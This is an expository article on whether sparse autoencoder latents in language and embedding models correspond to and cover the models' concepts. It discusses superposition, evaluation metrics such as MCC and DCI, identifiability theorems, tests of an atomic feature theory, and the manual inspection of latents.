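# Testing whether sparse representations separate and cover a model's concepts when no labels exist

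## Sparse representations, concepts and the two questions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model common in this research, the vector has 2,304 entries. Any information the model has computed about a sentence by a given layer, such as that it is in the past tense or comes from a news report, must be encoded in that layer's vectors. Interpretability is the field that tries to extract this information in a form people can read. One of its most popular tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry of the longer list stands for one thing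 a person could name. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the things the model represents.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest approach would be to skip the second network and read the activation vector entry by entry. When a layer applies its nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons, and some neurons are readable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in vision models that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where a neuron is far more often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

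Their explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space with *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. Directions that overlap slightly interfere with each other, so activity along one looks like faint activity along the other. When few features are active at once, these faint signals rarely add up to a strong one, and a nonlinear function can filter most of them out.

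Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that had to compress five made-up features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. The two directions further away get a negative reading, which a ReLU (the function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes. Each of the two coordinates mixes at least four of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated, so neither coordinate is much use on its own.

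*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the conditions as an ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. When features outnumber neurons, they can't each have their own neuron. But even a network with enough neurons for every feature can have polysemantic neurons if its feature directions don't line up with them, so *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as one possible cause of polysemanticity rather than another name for it. The pentagon also comes from a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what to generalise from that model to real networks, whereas using SAEs more or less assumes that the picture holds there.

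### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, then one can try to learn the stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as follows, for an activation vector *x* with *d* entries and a list *z* of *n* latents, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

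$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts an offset from the vector, multiplies by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which leaves one number per latent. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is its column in the matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub>. The decoder rebuilds the vector as *x̂*, the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. The latents and their decoder directions make up the dictionary. Training minimises the loss on the second line, which uses no labels. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total size of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero.

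People usually describe the result by its L0, the average number of latents active on one input, and its explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction reproduces.

SAE variants differ mainly in how they keep the list sparse:

- A ReLU SAE relies on the penalty in the loss above, which has the side effect of shrinking the active latents too.
- A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input.
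- A BatchTopK SAE, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spends the same budget over a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one; after training, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains, a single global threshold takes over.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), zeroes every latent that stays below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly.
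- A Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of nested portions of the dictionary, so that the first latents have to do a passable job alone, and usually leaves the sparsity itself to BatchTopK.

Nothing in these recipes makes a latent meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by storing each one as its own latent, yet reveal nothing about the model. A useless dictionary can therefore achieve good reconstruction at low L0, so evidence that a dictionary is useful has to come from elsewhere.

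### Latents, concepts and true features

Much of the literature uses "feature" for the learned dimension, for what it is meant to represent and for the model's own unit of computation, which makes it easy to assume that the three coincide. Suppose that one dimension of an SAE is active on "walked", "said" and "was" in newspaper text. That dimension is a latent, a number that the SAE computes. The concept we would assign to it is past tense. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defines a semantic concept as a notion that natural language can describe, which in images can be anything from a whole scene or object to a part, material, texture or colour. The model itself may use neither the latent nor the concept. It may instead represent something like "event that a source reports as finished", for which English has no handy word. The true feature is the unit that the model does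 use, if there is one.

In synthetic data the true features are known, because the experimenter chooses them and builds the activation vectors from them. A trained language or vision model comes with no list of true features to check against. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers train SAEs on proxies like sparsity and reconstruction.

It is doubtful that a single correct list of a model's concepts exists. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property humans understand" excludes anything a protein-folding model might have discovered that chemists have not. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but conceded that this is slightly circular.

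Granularity is also a problem. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, illustrate it with a current flowing through a resistor. Temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured separately, but two physical laws relate them, so only two can vary freely. A representation with all four is a reasonable description of the circuit, and so is one with just temperature and current. The choice between them depends on the purpose and can't be settled by examining the representation alone.

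### Why a few labelled concepts do not fill the gap

The obvious fallback is to label examples of some concepts that surely matter and check whether the SAE has found them. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) on every latent separately and recorded the best result. The procedure takes little compute and catches bad dictionaries. But their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4's activations, has 16 million latents. Even if every task picked out a different latent perfectly, the test would validate only about four latents in a million. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the metric relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

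Adding more labels of the usual kind would help less than one might expect, because people label what they need for a particular task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, notes that image datasets mostly label objects, because they are made for object detection, and ignore features such as lighting or furniture style. An unsupervised method may well discover a concept for lighting, but there would be no labels to check it against. The survey also cites a standard dermatology dataset whose attributes may lack the key concept a model used to decide whether a skin lesion was malignant. The problem is worse in materials science, where often even specialists do not know which patterns matter and so cannot provide the labels.

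### Correspondence and coverage

Even without labels, we want to know two things about an SAE's dictionary. The first is whether its latents correspond one to one with concepts. This requires both disentanglement, the degree to which each latent responds to only one concept, and compactness, the degree to which each concept is represented by only one latent. Either can fail without the other. The second is coverage, or whether the latents together capture everything the model encodes.

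We can infer little about one question from a good answer to the other. The raw activation vector trivially covers everything the model encodes at its layer, but its neurons are polysemantic. A dictionary with a single latent that tracks past tense flawlessly has perfect correspondence but almost no coverage.

"Completeness" has different meanings in different papers. In the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), the best-known scores for correspondence, it measures whether one latent captures the whole of a concept. *DCI-ES*, an extension of the framework by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), mentions "compactness" as an alternative name for this. In work on concept-based explanations, completeness means that the set of concepts as a whole covers what the model encodes. Karvonen and colleagues use the word for a concept that a *small group* of latents captures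 fully. Below, "compactness" refers to the DCI sense and "concept completeness" to coverage. When a paper reports low completeness for an SAE, it may mean that concepts are spread over too many latents, which can happen even if the SAE has missed nothing.

### The mean correlation coefficient

When labels or true features are available, the most common single score for correspondence is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on recovering hidden sources from mixed signals, computes the correlation between every learned dimension and every known one, finds the pairing that makes the total as large as possible, and averages over the pairs. For *K* concepts *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>K</sub>:

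$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_{\pi(j)},\, c_j)\big|$$

Here π assigns a different latent to each concept. A score of 1 means every concept has its own latent that matches it exactly, apart from scale and sign.

Some papers relax the pairing. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes the best latent for each concept and averages the scores, so two concepts can share a latent. The difference matters when latents are polysemantic. Suppose latent 1 is the sum of two independent concepts with equal variance, and the other latents carry nothing. Latent 1 then correlates at 0.71 with each concept, so the relaxed score is 0.71. Under strict pairing, one of the concepts is matched to an unrelated latent, and the score is about 0.35.

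Joshi and colleagues tested MCC on codes that they constructed by hand, so any wrong score came from the metric rather than from training. Two of their results bear directly on SAEs. First, if the concepts are strongly correlated in the data, for example because nearly all the science articles in a labelled set are cheerful, MCC approaches 1 even for a code that mixes everything together. Second, noise can score well when there are few labelled inputs, because the best match among *n* random latents will always show some correlation by chance. They derive a floor for this chance score that scales as √(2 ln *n* / *N*) for *N* inputs. For 16,384 latents, the floor is about 0.14 with a thousand labelled inputs and 0.44 with a hundred. It rises only slowly with the width of the dictionary, so whether a middling MCC means anything depends mostly on the number of labelled examples.

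### The DCI scores, with a worked example

MCC is a single number and cannot distinguish a concept spread over several latents from a latent that encodes several concepts. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, distinguish the two. They train one probe per concept to predict it from all the latents, then measure how much the probe relies on each latent. This gives a matrix *R* with a row for each latent and a column for each concept, where *R*<sub>ij</sub> is the importance of latent *i* for concept *j* and each column sums to 1.

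Disentanglement looks along the rows. Each row first gets rescaled to sum to 1, and the score of latent *i* is 1 minus the entropy of the result, a measure of how evenly the importance is spread, with the logarithm taken to the base *K*, the number of concepts:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

The overall score is a weighted average in which the weight of each latent is its share of all the importance in the matrix, so that latents irrelevant to every labelled concept drop out. Compactness does the same down the columns, this time with the number of latents *n* as the base, and then takes a plain average over the concepts:

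$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{ij}\log_n R_{ij}$$

Terms with zero importance count as zero. Informativeness, the third score, is simply how well the probes predict.

Suppose there are four latents and two concepts, A and B. Concept A is split equally between latents 1 and 2, latent 3 represents B, and latent 4 represents neither.

| Latent | Importance for A | Importance for B | Disentanglement | Weight |
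|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Every latent in use serves a single concept, so disentanglement is 1. The entropy of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) to base 4 is 0.5, so A's compactness is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. B's compactness is 1, so the average is 0.75. If both concepts are instead moved wholly into latent 1, both columns become (1, 0, 0, 0) and compactness is 1. The only nonzero row becomes (0.5, 0.5) after rescaling. Its entropy to base 2 is 1, so disentanglement is 1 − 1 = 0.

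The rescaling of the rows is easy to overlook, and Mueller and colleagues omit it from the formula in their main text. Without it, latent 1 in the first example scores 0.5 instead of 1 merely because it has a partner, which is what the other score is meant to measure.

Because of the base of its logarithm, compactness also depends on the number of latents. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a concept that two latents share equally has a compactness of 0.93, and even an equal split over ten latents scores 0.76. The same split scores higher in a wider SAE, so a compactness score means little without the number of latents. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticizes the use of entropy in the disentanglement score. A latent that captures one concept well and all the others equally badly ought to score high, but the many small importances add up and lower its score. The paper constructs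 such a case with a score of 0.6. The choice of probe also affects the results. Eastwood and Williams scored the same ten-dimensional code for pictures of a teapot at 0.75 for disentanglement with a linear probe and at 0.91 with a random forest.

Mueller and colleagues applied these scores to SAEs on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Disentanglement was high for every type of SAE they tried, but compactness was low. Most latents responded to one concept, while a probe generally needed about ten latents before its performance on a concept levelled off. This pattern, which also appears in the first example above, is usually called splitting.

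The low compactness score is probably more reliable than the high disentanglement score. Joshi and colleagues found that the disentanglement score of a thoroughly mixed code rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of code dimensions per true feature increased from one and a half to ten. An SAE judged on four concepts has thousands of latents per concept, so its high score may partly reflect its size. The SAEs do seem to have separated something, because the raw activation vectors in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues did not score as high. But those vectors also have fewer dimensions than the SAEs have latents, so the comparison cannot fully rule out an effect of size.

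### What happens to a concept that nobody labelled

Both scores can fall when a listed concept is missing from the latents, but not reliably. Joshi and colleagues deleted true features from a code one at a time while keeping all ten on the list. Disentanglement fell steadily because the probes had to predict features the code no longer encoded. MCC stayed at 1.0 even with one feature left, because it averaged only over the pairs it could form. An SAE has far more latents than any list has concepts, so every concept will be paired with some latent, and a missing concept should show up as a weak correlation.

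Neither MCC nor the DCI scores measure how well an SAE captures concepts missing from the list, because MCC averages only over the listed concepts and the matrix *R* has columns only for them. Suppose that in the first example the model also encodes a third concept, C, which is independent of A and B and has no labels. If the SAE fails to capture C, *R* doesn't change, so disentanglement is still 1 and compactness 0.75, and MCC stays the same too. If latent 4, which looked idle, in fact tracks C perfectly, its weight is still zero, and the DCI scores are the same as if it were dead.

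Latent 3 may instead respond to both B and C. It is then polysemantic, but its disentanglement is still 1 because C has no label. MCC may fall slightly, because activity on C weakens the latent's correlation with B, but the lower score doesn't identify a second concept as the cause. Only a label for C would reveal it. Adding that label adds the column (0, 0, 1, 0), which lowers the disentanglement of latent 3 to 0.37 and the overall score from 1 to 0.58, even though the SAE has not changed.

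## Whether data without labels can pin down concepts

Without labels, the only evidence about a model's concepts is its activation vectors and the inputs that produced them. If two different sets of concepts would produce exactly the same vectors, no amount of data can show which set the model uses, and we couldn't detect that an SAE had learned the wrong one. So before asking whether latents and concepts correspond one to one, we need to know whether the data determine the concepts at all.

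### Identifiability and the rotation problem

Concepts are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) formalizes this by modeling activation vectors as the result of two steps. The concepts take random values from some distribution, then a mixing rule turns these values into a vector. An analyst sees only the distribution of the vectors. The concepts are identifiable if any two such processes that meet the assumptions and produce the same distribution of vectors also agree on the concepts, up to differences that don't matter. Order and scale usually don't matter, because an analyst can't tell from the vectors which concept should come first or what unit to measure it in.

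Suppose a vision model encodes the size *c*<sub>1</sub> and the brightness *c*<sub>2</sub> of an object along two directions *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>. Both concepts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other. Now take two mixtures of the concepts, and mix the directions in the same way:

$$u_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt2},\quad u_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt2},\quad b_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

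Multiplying out gives *u*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> = *c*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, so both descriptions produce the same vector for every image. The mixtures are also independent with mean 0 and variance 1, because a cloud of points from two such normal distributions looks the same from every angle. One description has separate latents for size and brightness, while each latent in the other responds equally to both, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

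The problem extends beyond normal distributions. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello concludes that learning disentangled representations without supervision is theoretically impossible. The theorem behind this first appeared in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), by Locatello and colleagues. It assumes two or more independent concepts whose values have a probability density, and it allows any mixing rule. The proof works by stretching the scale of each concept until its distribution is normal, rotating as above, and undoing the stretching. The new concepts have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new concept depends on all the old ones. Because there are infinitely many rotations, there are infinitely many rival sets of concepts.

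A few labels can get around the result. On seven datasets, Locatello found that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples were enough to train and select disentangled representations. But labeling requires knowing which concepts to label, and we don't know that for a language model.

### What sparsity changes

The theorem doesn't apply to SAEs because they make stronger assumptions. Their linear decoder rules out most of the strange mixing rules that the theorem allows. But linearity alone isn't enough to pin down the concepts, since the example with size and brightness was already linear.

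Squires and Ravikumar give a way to work out what a set of assumptions leaves undetermined. Under mild technical conditions, a transformation of the concepts can cause ambiguity only if it keeps their distribution within what the assumptions allow and can be undone by switching to another permitted mixing rule. In the example, a linear rule can undo any invertible linear transformation, but the assumptions that the concepts are independent and have unit variance narrow these to rotations and reflections. If at most one concept has a normal distribution, a classical theorem from independent component analysis narrows them further to changes of order and sign. However, independent component analysis usually needs at least as many dimensions as concepts, and under superposition there are fewer.

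Sparsity removes the rotation in another way. Suppose the two concepts are usually absent and rarely occur together. Then most vectors that contain either of them lie along *a*<sub>1</sub> or *a*<sub>2</sub>. The original description needs one active latent for such a vector and the rotated one needs two, so a preference for few active latents favours the original. Locatello's theorem doesn't apply here either, because a quantity that is exactly zero most of the time has no density.

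### The classical condition for a unique dictionary

Whether sparsity can pin down concepts also depends on the feature directions. In the pentagon from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, five features share two dimensions. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the second direction, with length 2 cos 72° ≈ 0.62. The same vector could therefore represent either those two features at strength 1 or the second feature alone at about 0.62.

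The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels to zero. If at most *s* latents are active at once, a spark greater than 2*s* guarantees that no vector has more than one sparse description. Subtracting one description from another would give a combination of at most 2*s* directions that cancels to zero, which is impossible with a spark that large. The pentagon has a spark of 3, so descriptions are guaranteed to be unique with one active latent but not with two.

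The same condition also makes the dictionary unique. Squires and Ravikumar rederive this result, which goes back to Aharon and colleagues in 2006. Suppose two dictionaries of the same size both satisfy the condition and explain the same data with at most *s* active latents. Each group of *s* directions in the first dictionary spans a subspace, which must coincide with the subspace spanned by some group in the second. The subspaces of all the groups that include a given direction intersect only along that direction, so the second dictionary must contain it too. The two dictionaries can therefore differ only in the order and scale of their directions.

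The argument needs data for every group of *s* latents. With 16,384 latents of which 64 are active, there are more than 10<sup>180</sup> groups, so no real dataset comes close to covering them. SAE training also doesn't enforce the condition on the spark. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it on the decoder directions after training. Computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries, but a lower bound is easy to compute. It is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. This bound is often too loose to help. If the two most similar directions have a cosine of 0.1, it guarantees uniqueness for at most five active latents, while SAEs typically use dozens. Passing the check would also show only that no *other* dictionary of the assumed kind fits equally well, not that the model stores its concepts in this way.

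### The atomic theory

The classical result compares dictionaries of equal size and sparsity that fit the data perfectly. In practice nobody knows the right size, and an SAE is probably too small and fits imperfectly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the mathematics to this situation and derives predictions from it.

Their starting point is a single postulate. There are *M* directions of unit length, the columns of a matrix *A*, such that the model's vector for every input *x* is

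$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where *z*(*x*) is a list of *M* nonnegative numbers, at most *K* of which are above zero. The directions must also satisfy a quantitative version of the spark condition, by which no combination of 2*K* or fewer directions may come close to cancelling. The entries of *z* are the "atomic features", or atoms, and they would be the model's true features if the postulate holds.

The first theorem concerns other dictionaries that reproduce every vector exactly and meet the same condition on their directions. None of them can reproduce every vector with fewer than *K* active latents. A dictionary with the same size and number of active latents as the atomic one must be identical to it apart from order. A dictionary with even one fewer direction must sometimes use at least 2*K* active latents. The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that also use more active latents.

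This result requires that, for every set of *K* atoms, there are inputs that use only atoms from this set, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices can contain them all. Peng and colleagues illustrate why this matters with somebody who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and might save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". The first tree without a sidewalk would then require "sidewalktree" plus a word for the absence of a sidewalk, which is no better than having separate words for the two. Inputs that show the atoms apart thus penalise a dictionary that merges them.

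The second theorem, the recovery principle, deals with SAEs that are too small. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. An SAE with *m* latents recovers atom *i* if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant *C* that doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. The sum measures how much activity is left over for atoms that would not fit even if the SAE had one latent for each of the *m* most common ones. "Recovers" means that one decoder direction is almost parallel to the atom's direction and that a latent is active on almost the same inputs. As an SAE grows, the leftover shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer and rarer atoms.

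The theorem requires that the SAE allow *K* active latents, that its error be within a constant factor of the best possible, and that, for any two atoms, each regularly occur without the other. The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of *m*, the number of latents. Up to a constant factor, that is 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. In simulations with 4,096 known atoms, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

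A third theorem covers hierarchies, in which a parent such as "music" is active whenever a child such as "jazz" is. The data determine when each atom is active but not its exact direction. One can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and compensate by raising the parent's activity whenever the child is active, without changing any data vector or the number of active latents.

### Three tests on embedding models

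The theory implies that many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms common in both, and that a large enough SAE should have latents for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model.

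A latent counted as persistent across SAE sizes if a one-to-one matching paired it, in every larger SAE, with a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave 59.7% for the Gemini model and 66.4% for Nemotron.

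Chance can't explain this, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions practically never reach a cosine of 0.7. The 70% figure doesn't hold at every size. With 32,768 latents, the shares were 48.5% and 38.9%, even though only two larger SAEs remained in which to find a match. The number of persistent latents in the Gemini SAEs still grew as predicted, from 303 at 512 latents to 2,974 at 4,096 and 15,881 at 32,768. In larger SAEs, latents that were active more often were clearly more likely to persist.

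SAEs with 16,384 latents were then trained on five collections of text, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the SAE trained on another collection. For comparison, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, was run on the same collections. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%.

This is good evidence that the overlap isn't just a by-product of similar texts, but PCA is a weak baseline. Its directions must be at right angles, and there are far fewer of them than latents, which leaves fewer candidates for a match. Also, eight of the ten possible pairs of collections share at least one dataset.

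The third test used three labelled hierarchies: words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by taxonomic rank. For each label, the best single latent was picked on half of the examples and scored on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

Some parents went missing at medium sizes and came back later. For the Gemini model, the table gives the share of words with a given beginning on which the best latent for "starts with a" was active:

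| Latents in the SAE | Active latents per input | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with a toy case in which the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog". An SAE with one latent available for these concepts learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active on all pets. With three, it can learn the atoms themselves. But the two blends need only one active latent per animal, while the atoms need two. A tight limit on active latents therefore favours the blends even when the dictionary has room for the atoms.

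The limit on active latents seems to matter more than the size of the SAE. In the table, the largest SAE has four times as many active latents as the others. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. So the test supports the claim that parents and children can have separate latents in one SAE, but gives much less support to the idea that a lost parent returns because the SAE has grown.

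### What the tests leave open

The theorems assume that the SAE's limit on active latents equals the true *K*, which nobody knows for a real model. In the simulations, some deviation did little harm, but a limit that was much too low made the latents' activity far less persistent. When Peng and colleagues repeated the first test with 128 active latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. The result still holds, but the exact persistence figure depends on a setting that can't yet be derived from the theory.

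The evidence also comes only from embedding models. Most SAE research studies vectors from the middle layers of language models. Those vectors must carry whatever later layers use, including intermediate results that may not resemble properties of a text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such vectors next.

A more basic problem is that a latent can persist without being atomic. If two atoms practically always occur together in the training texts, SAEs of every size will merge them into the same latent, which will pass the first test. It may also pass the second if the atoms are inseparable in both collections. The many latents without a match are also hard to interpret. They may be blends of atoms, as the theory suggests, or a sign that part of the model's representation doesn't consist of atoms.

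### Concepts that never come apart

The theorems exclude concepts that always occur together because nothing in the data could separate them. If two concepts are always active at equal strength, their contribution to each vector is a multiple of *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>, and a single latent describes it perfectly. If their strengths vary independently, their contributions fill part of a plane. Two latents are then necessary, but many pairs of directions in that plane would work equally well, which is the rotation problem confined to one plane. Sparsity can't identify the right pair because every pair uses two active latents on every input.

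If two concepts always occur together in the data, an input that contains one without the other helps separate them, but somebody has to find or construct it. A larger SAE or more text of the same kind doesn't help. A latent that merges the two concepts isn't exactly a failure of the SAE, but it will mislead anyone who names it after only one of them and then applies it to new data where they occur separately.

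### Concepts with a shape

The postulate also assumes that each atom has one direction and a strength, but some concepts don't fit this form. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected activation vectors from one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that differed mainly in a single quantity. The vectors for days of the week lay on a circle, those for years on a helix, and those for colours on a curved surface. They call such shapes manifolds. Pushing the model's activations along a shape, say from Wednesday to Thursday, smoothly changed its next-word probabilities, so the model seems to use the shape.

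A single latent can't represent a circle because it can only add a positive multiple of one fixed direction, which traces out a ray. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild any point on the circle, with at most two active at a time. But the same three directions rotated by 10 degrees work equally well, so there is no unique solution for an SAE to find. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this may be one reason SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree.

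A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can handle a shape in several ways. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the shape, and every latent in the group contributes at every point on the shape. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, such as one latent for each day if the shape represents days. In dilution, many latents overlap without forming a compact group.

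Tests of five SAE designs on Llama mostly showed dilution. The best reconstruction of a shape kept improving as more latents were allowed, well past the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs had latents that tracked the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Each of these latents has a pattern that can be described, but none represents the year itself. Someone who reads them one at a time would see narrow detectors and could easily miss that they belong together.

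Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the groups from patterns of joint activity. They fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly one latent's activity raises or lowers the chance that another is active, given all the other latents. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. They consider the method a workaround rather than a solution, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

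Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes don't refute the atomic theory. If ordinary atoms with straight directions are active in overlapping sequence, their sums also trace a curve, and they report that small sets of latents reproduce the shapes for dates and colours. Both sides could be right about the geometry. They disagree about whether to count the circle of weekdays as one concept with a shape or as several concepts with correlated activity, and activation vectors alone may not be enough to settle this.

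### What each SAE design presupposes

An SAE's encoder limits what its latents can respond to, regardless of the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits for common designs. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can single out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. If cold, mild and hot lie in this order on a straight line, no such latent can be active on mild alone, because any boundary with mild on its active side also has cold or hot on that side.

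In a TopK SAE, latents compete to be among a fixed number that are active, which makes the regions where each latent activates more flexible. These regions depend mainly on the vector's angle, so the design suits concepts that point in different directions but has trouble with those that differ only in magnitude. Fixing the number of active latents works if all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions, but not if one is a single direction and another spans several dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can vary the number of active latents.

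Hindupur and colleagues report experiments, ranging from artificial data to real activations, in which SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. They conclude that no SAE design is best for every model. They compare this to Locatello's result because in both cases unsupervised learning succeeds only when its built-in assumptions match the data. The tests of the atomic theory used only TopK SAEs, so some of the agreement between those SAEs may come from their shared design.

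### When one latent per concept is a sensible target

One-to-one correspondence between latents and concepts is a fair requirement when a concept is either absent or present to some degree, occurs often, and sometimes occurs without each of the concepts that usually accompany it. "Text about jazz" plausibly meets these conditions. If a well-trained SAE with a reasonable number of active latents has no single latent for such a concept, or has one that also responds to something unrelated, that counts against the SAE.

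For a concept with a geometric shape, the sensible unit is a group of latents. The low compactness scores that Mueller and colleagues found for SAEs would then be partly a result of treating single latents as the unit, at least for concepts like dates. This explanation is less convincing for past tense. For concepts that always occur together in the data, the most we can ask is that one latent, or one small group, tracks the combination. The recovery principle gives no guarantee for rare concepts, so their absence from a dictionary is only weak evidence that the model doesn't encode them.

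Even in the best case, a latent matches one of the model's own units, and the mathematics does not guarantee that this unit is a concept people have a word for.

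## Reading latents by hand and with language models

Checking whether a latent matches a concept people have a word for requires looking at what activates it. Researchers first did this by hand. Language models can now do it for thousands of latents at a time, but they follow much the same procedure, and its weaknesses are easiest to see in the manual version.

### Inspecting a latent by hand

Researchers usually start by running a large collection of texts or images through the model and the SAE, sorting them by how strongly they activate the latent, and examining the top ten or twenty. For text, they read a short window around the token where the latent is most active. If the examples have something in common, that shared feature is a first guess at what the latent represents.

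The next step is to read inputs from further down the list, for example a few from each tenth of the inputs on which the latent is active. A latent may be active on many thousands of inputs, so the top twenty are a tiny and unusual sample.

To test whether a description is too broad, one has to look for inputs that fit the description but don't activate the latent. *SAGE* (2025) automates this test and gives an example from an SAE on the language model Qwen3-4B. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of latents, listed one latent as responding to English contractions with "n't". But of these contractions, the latent responded only to "can't", not to "won't" or "don't".

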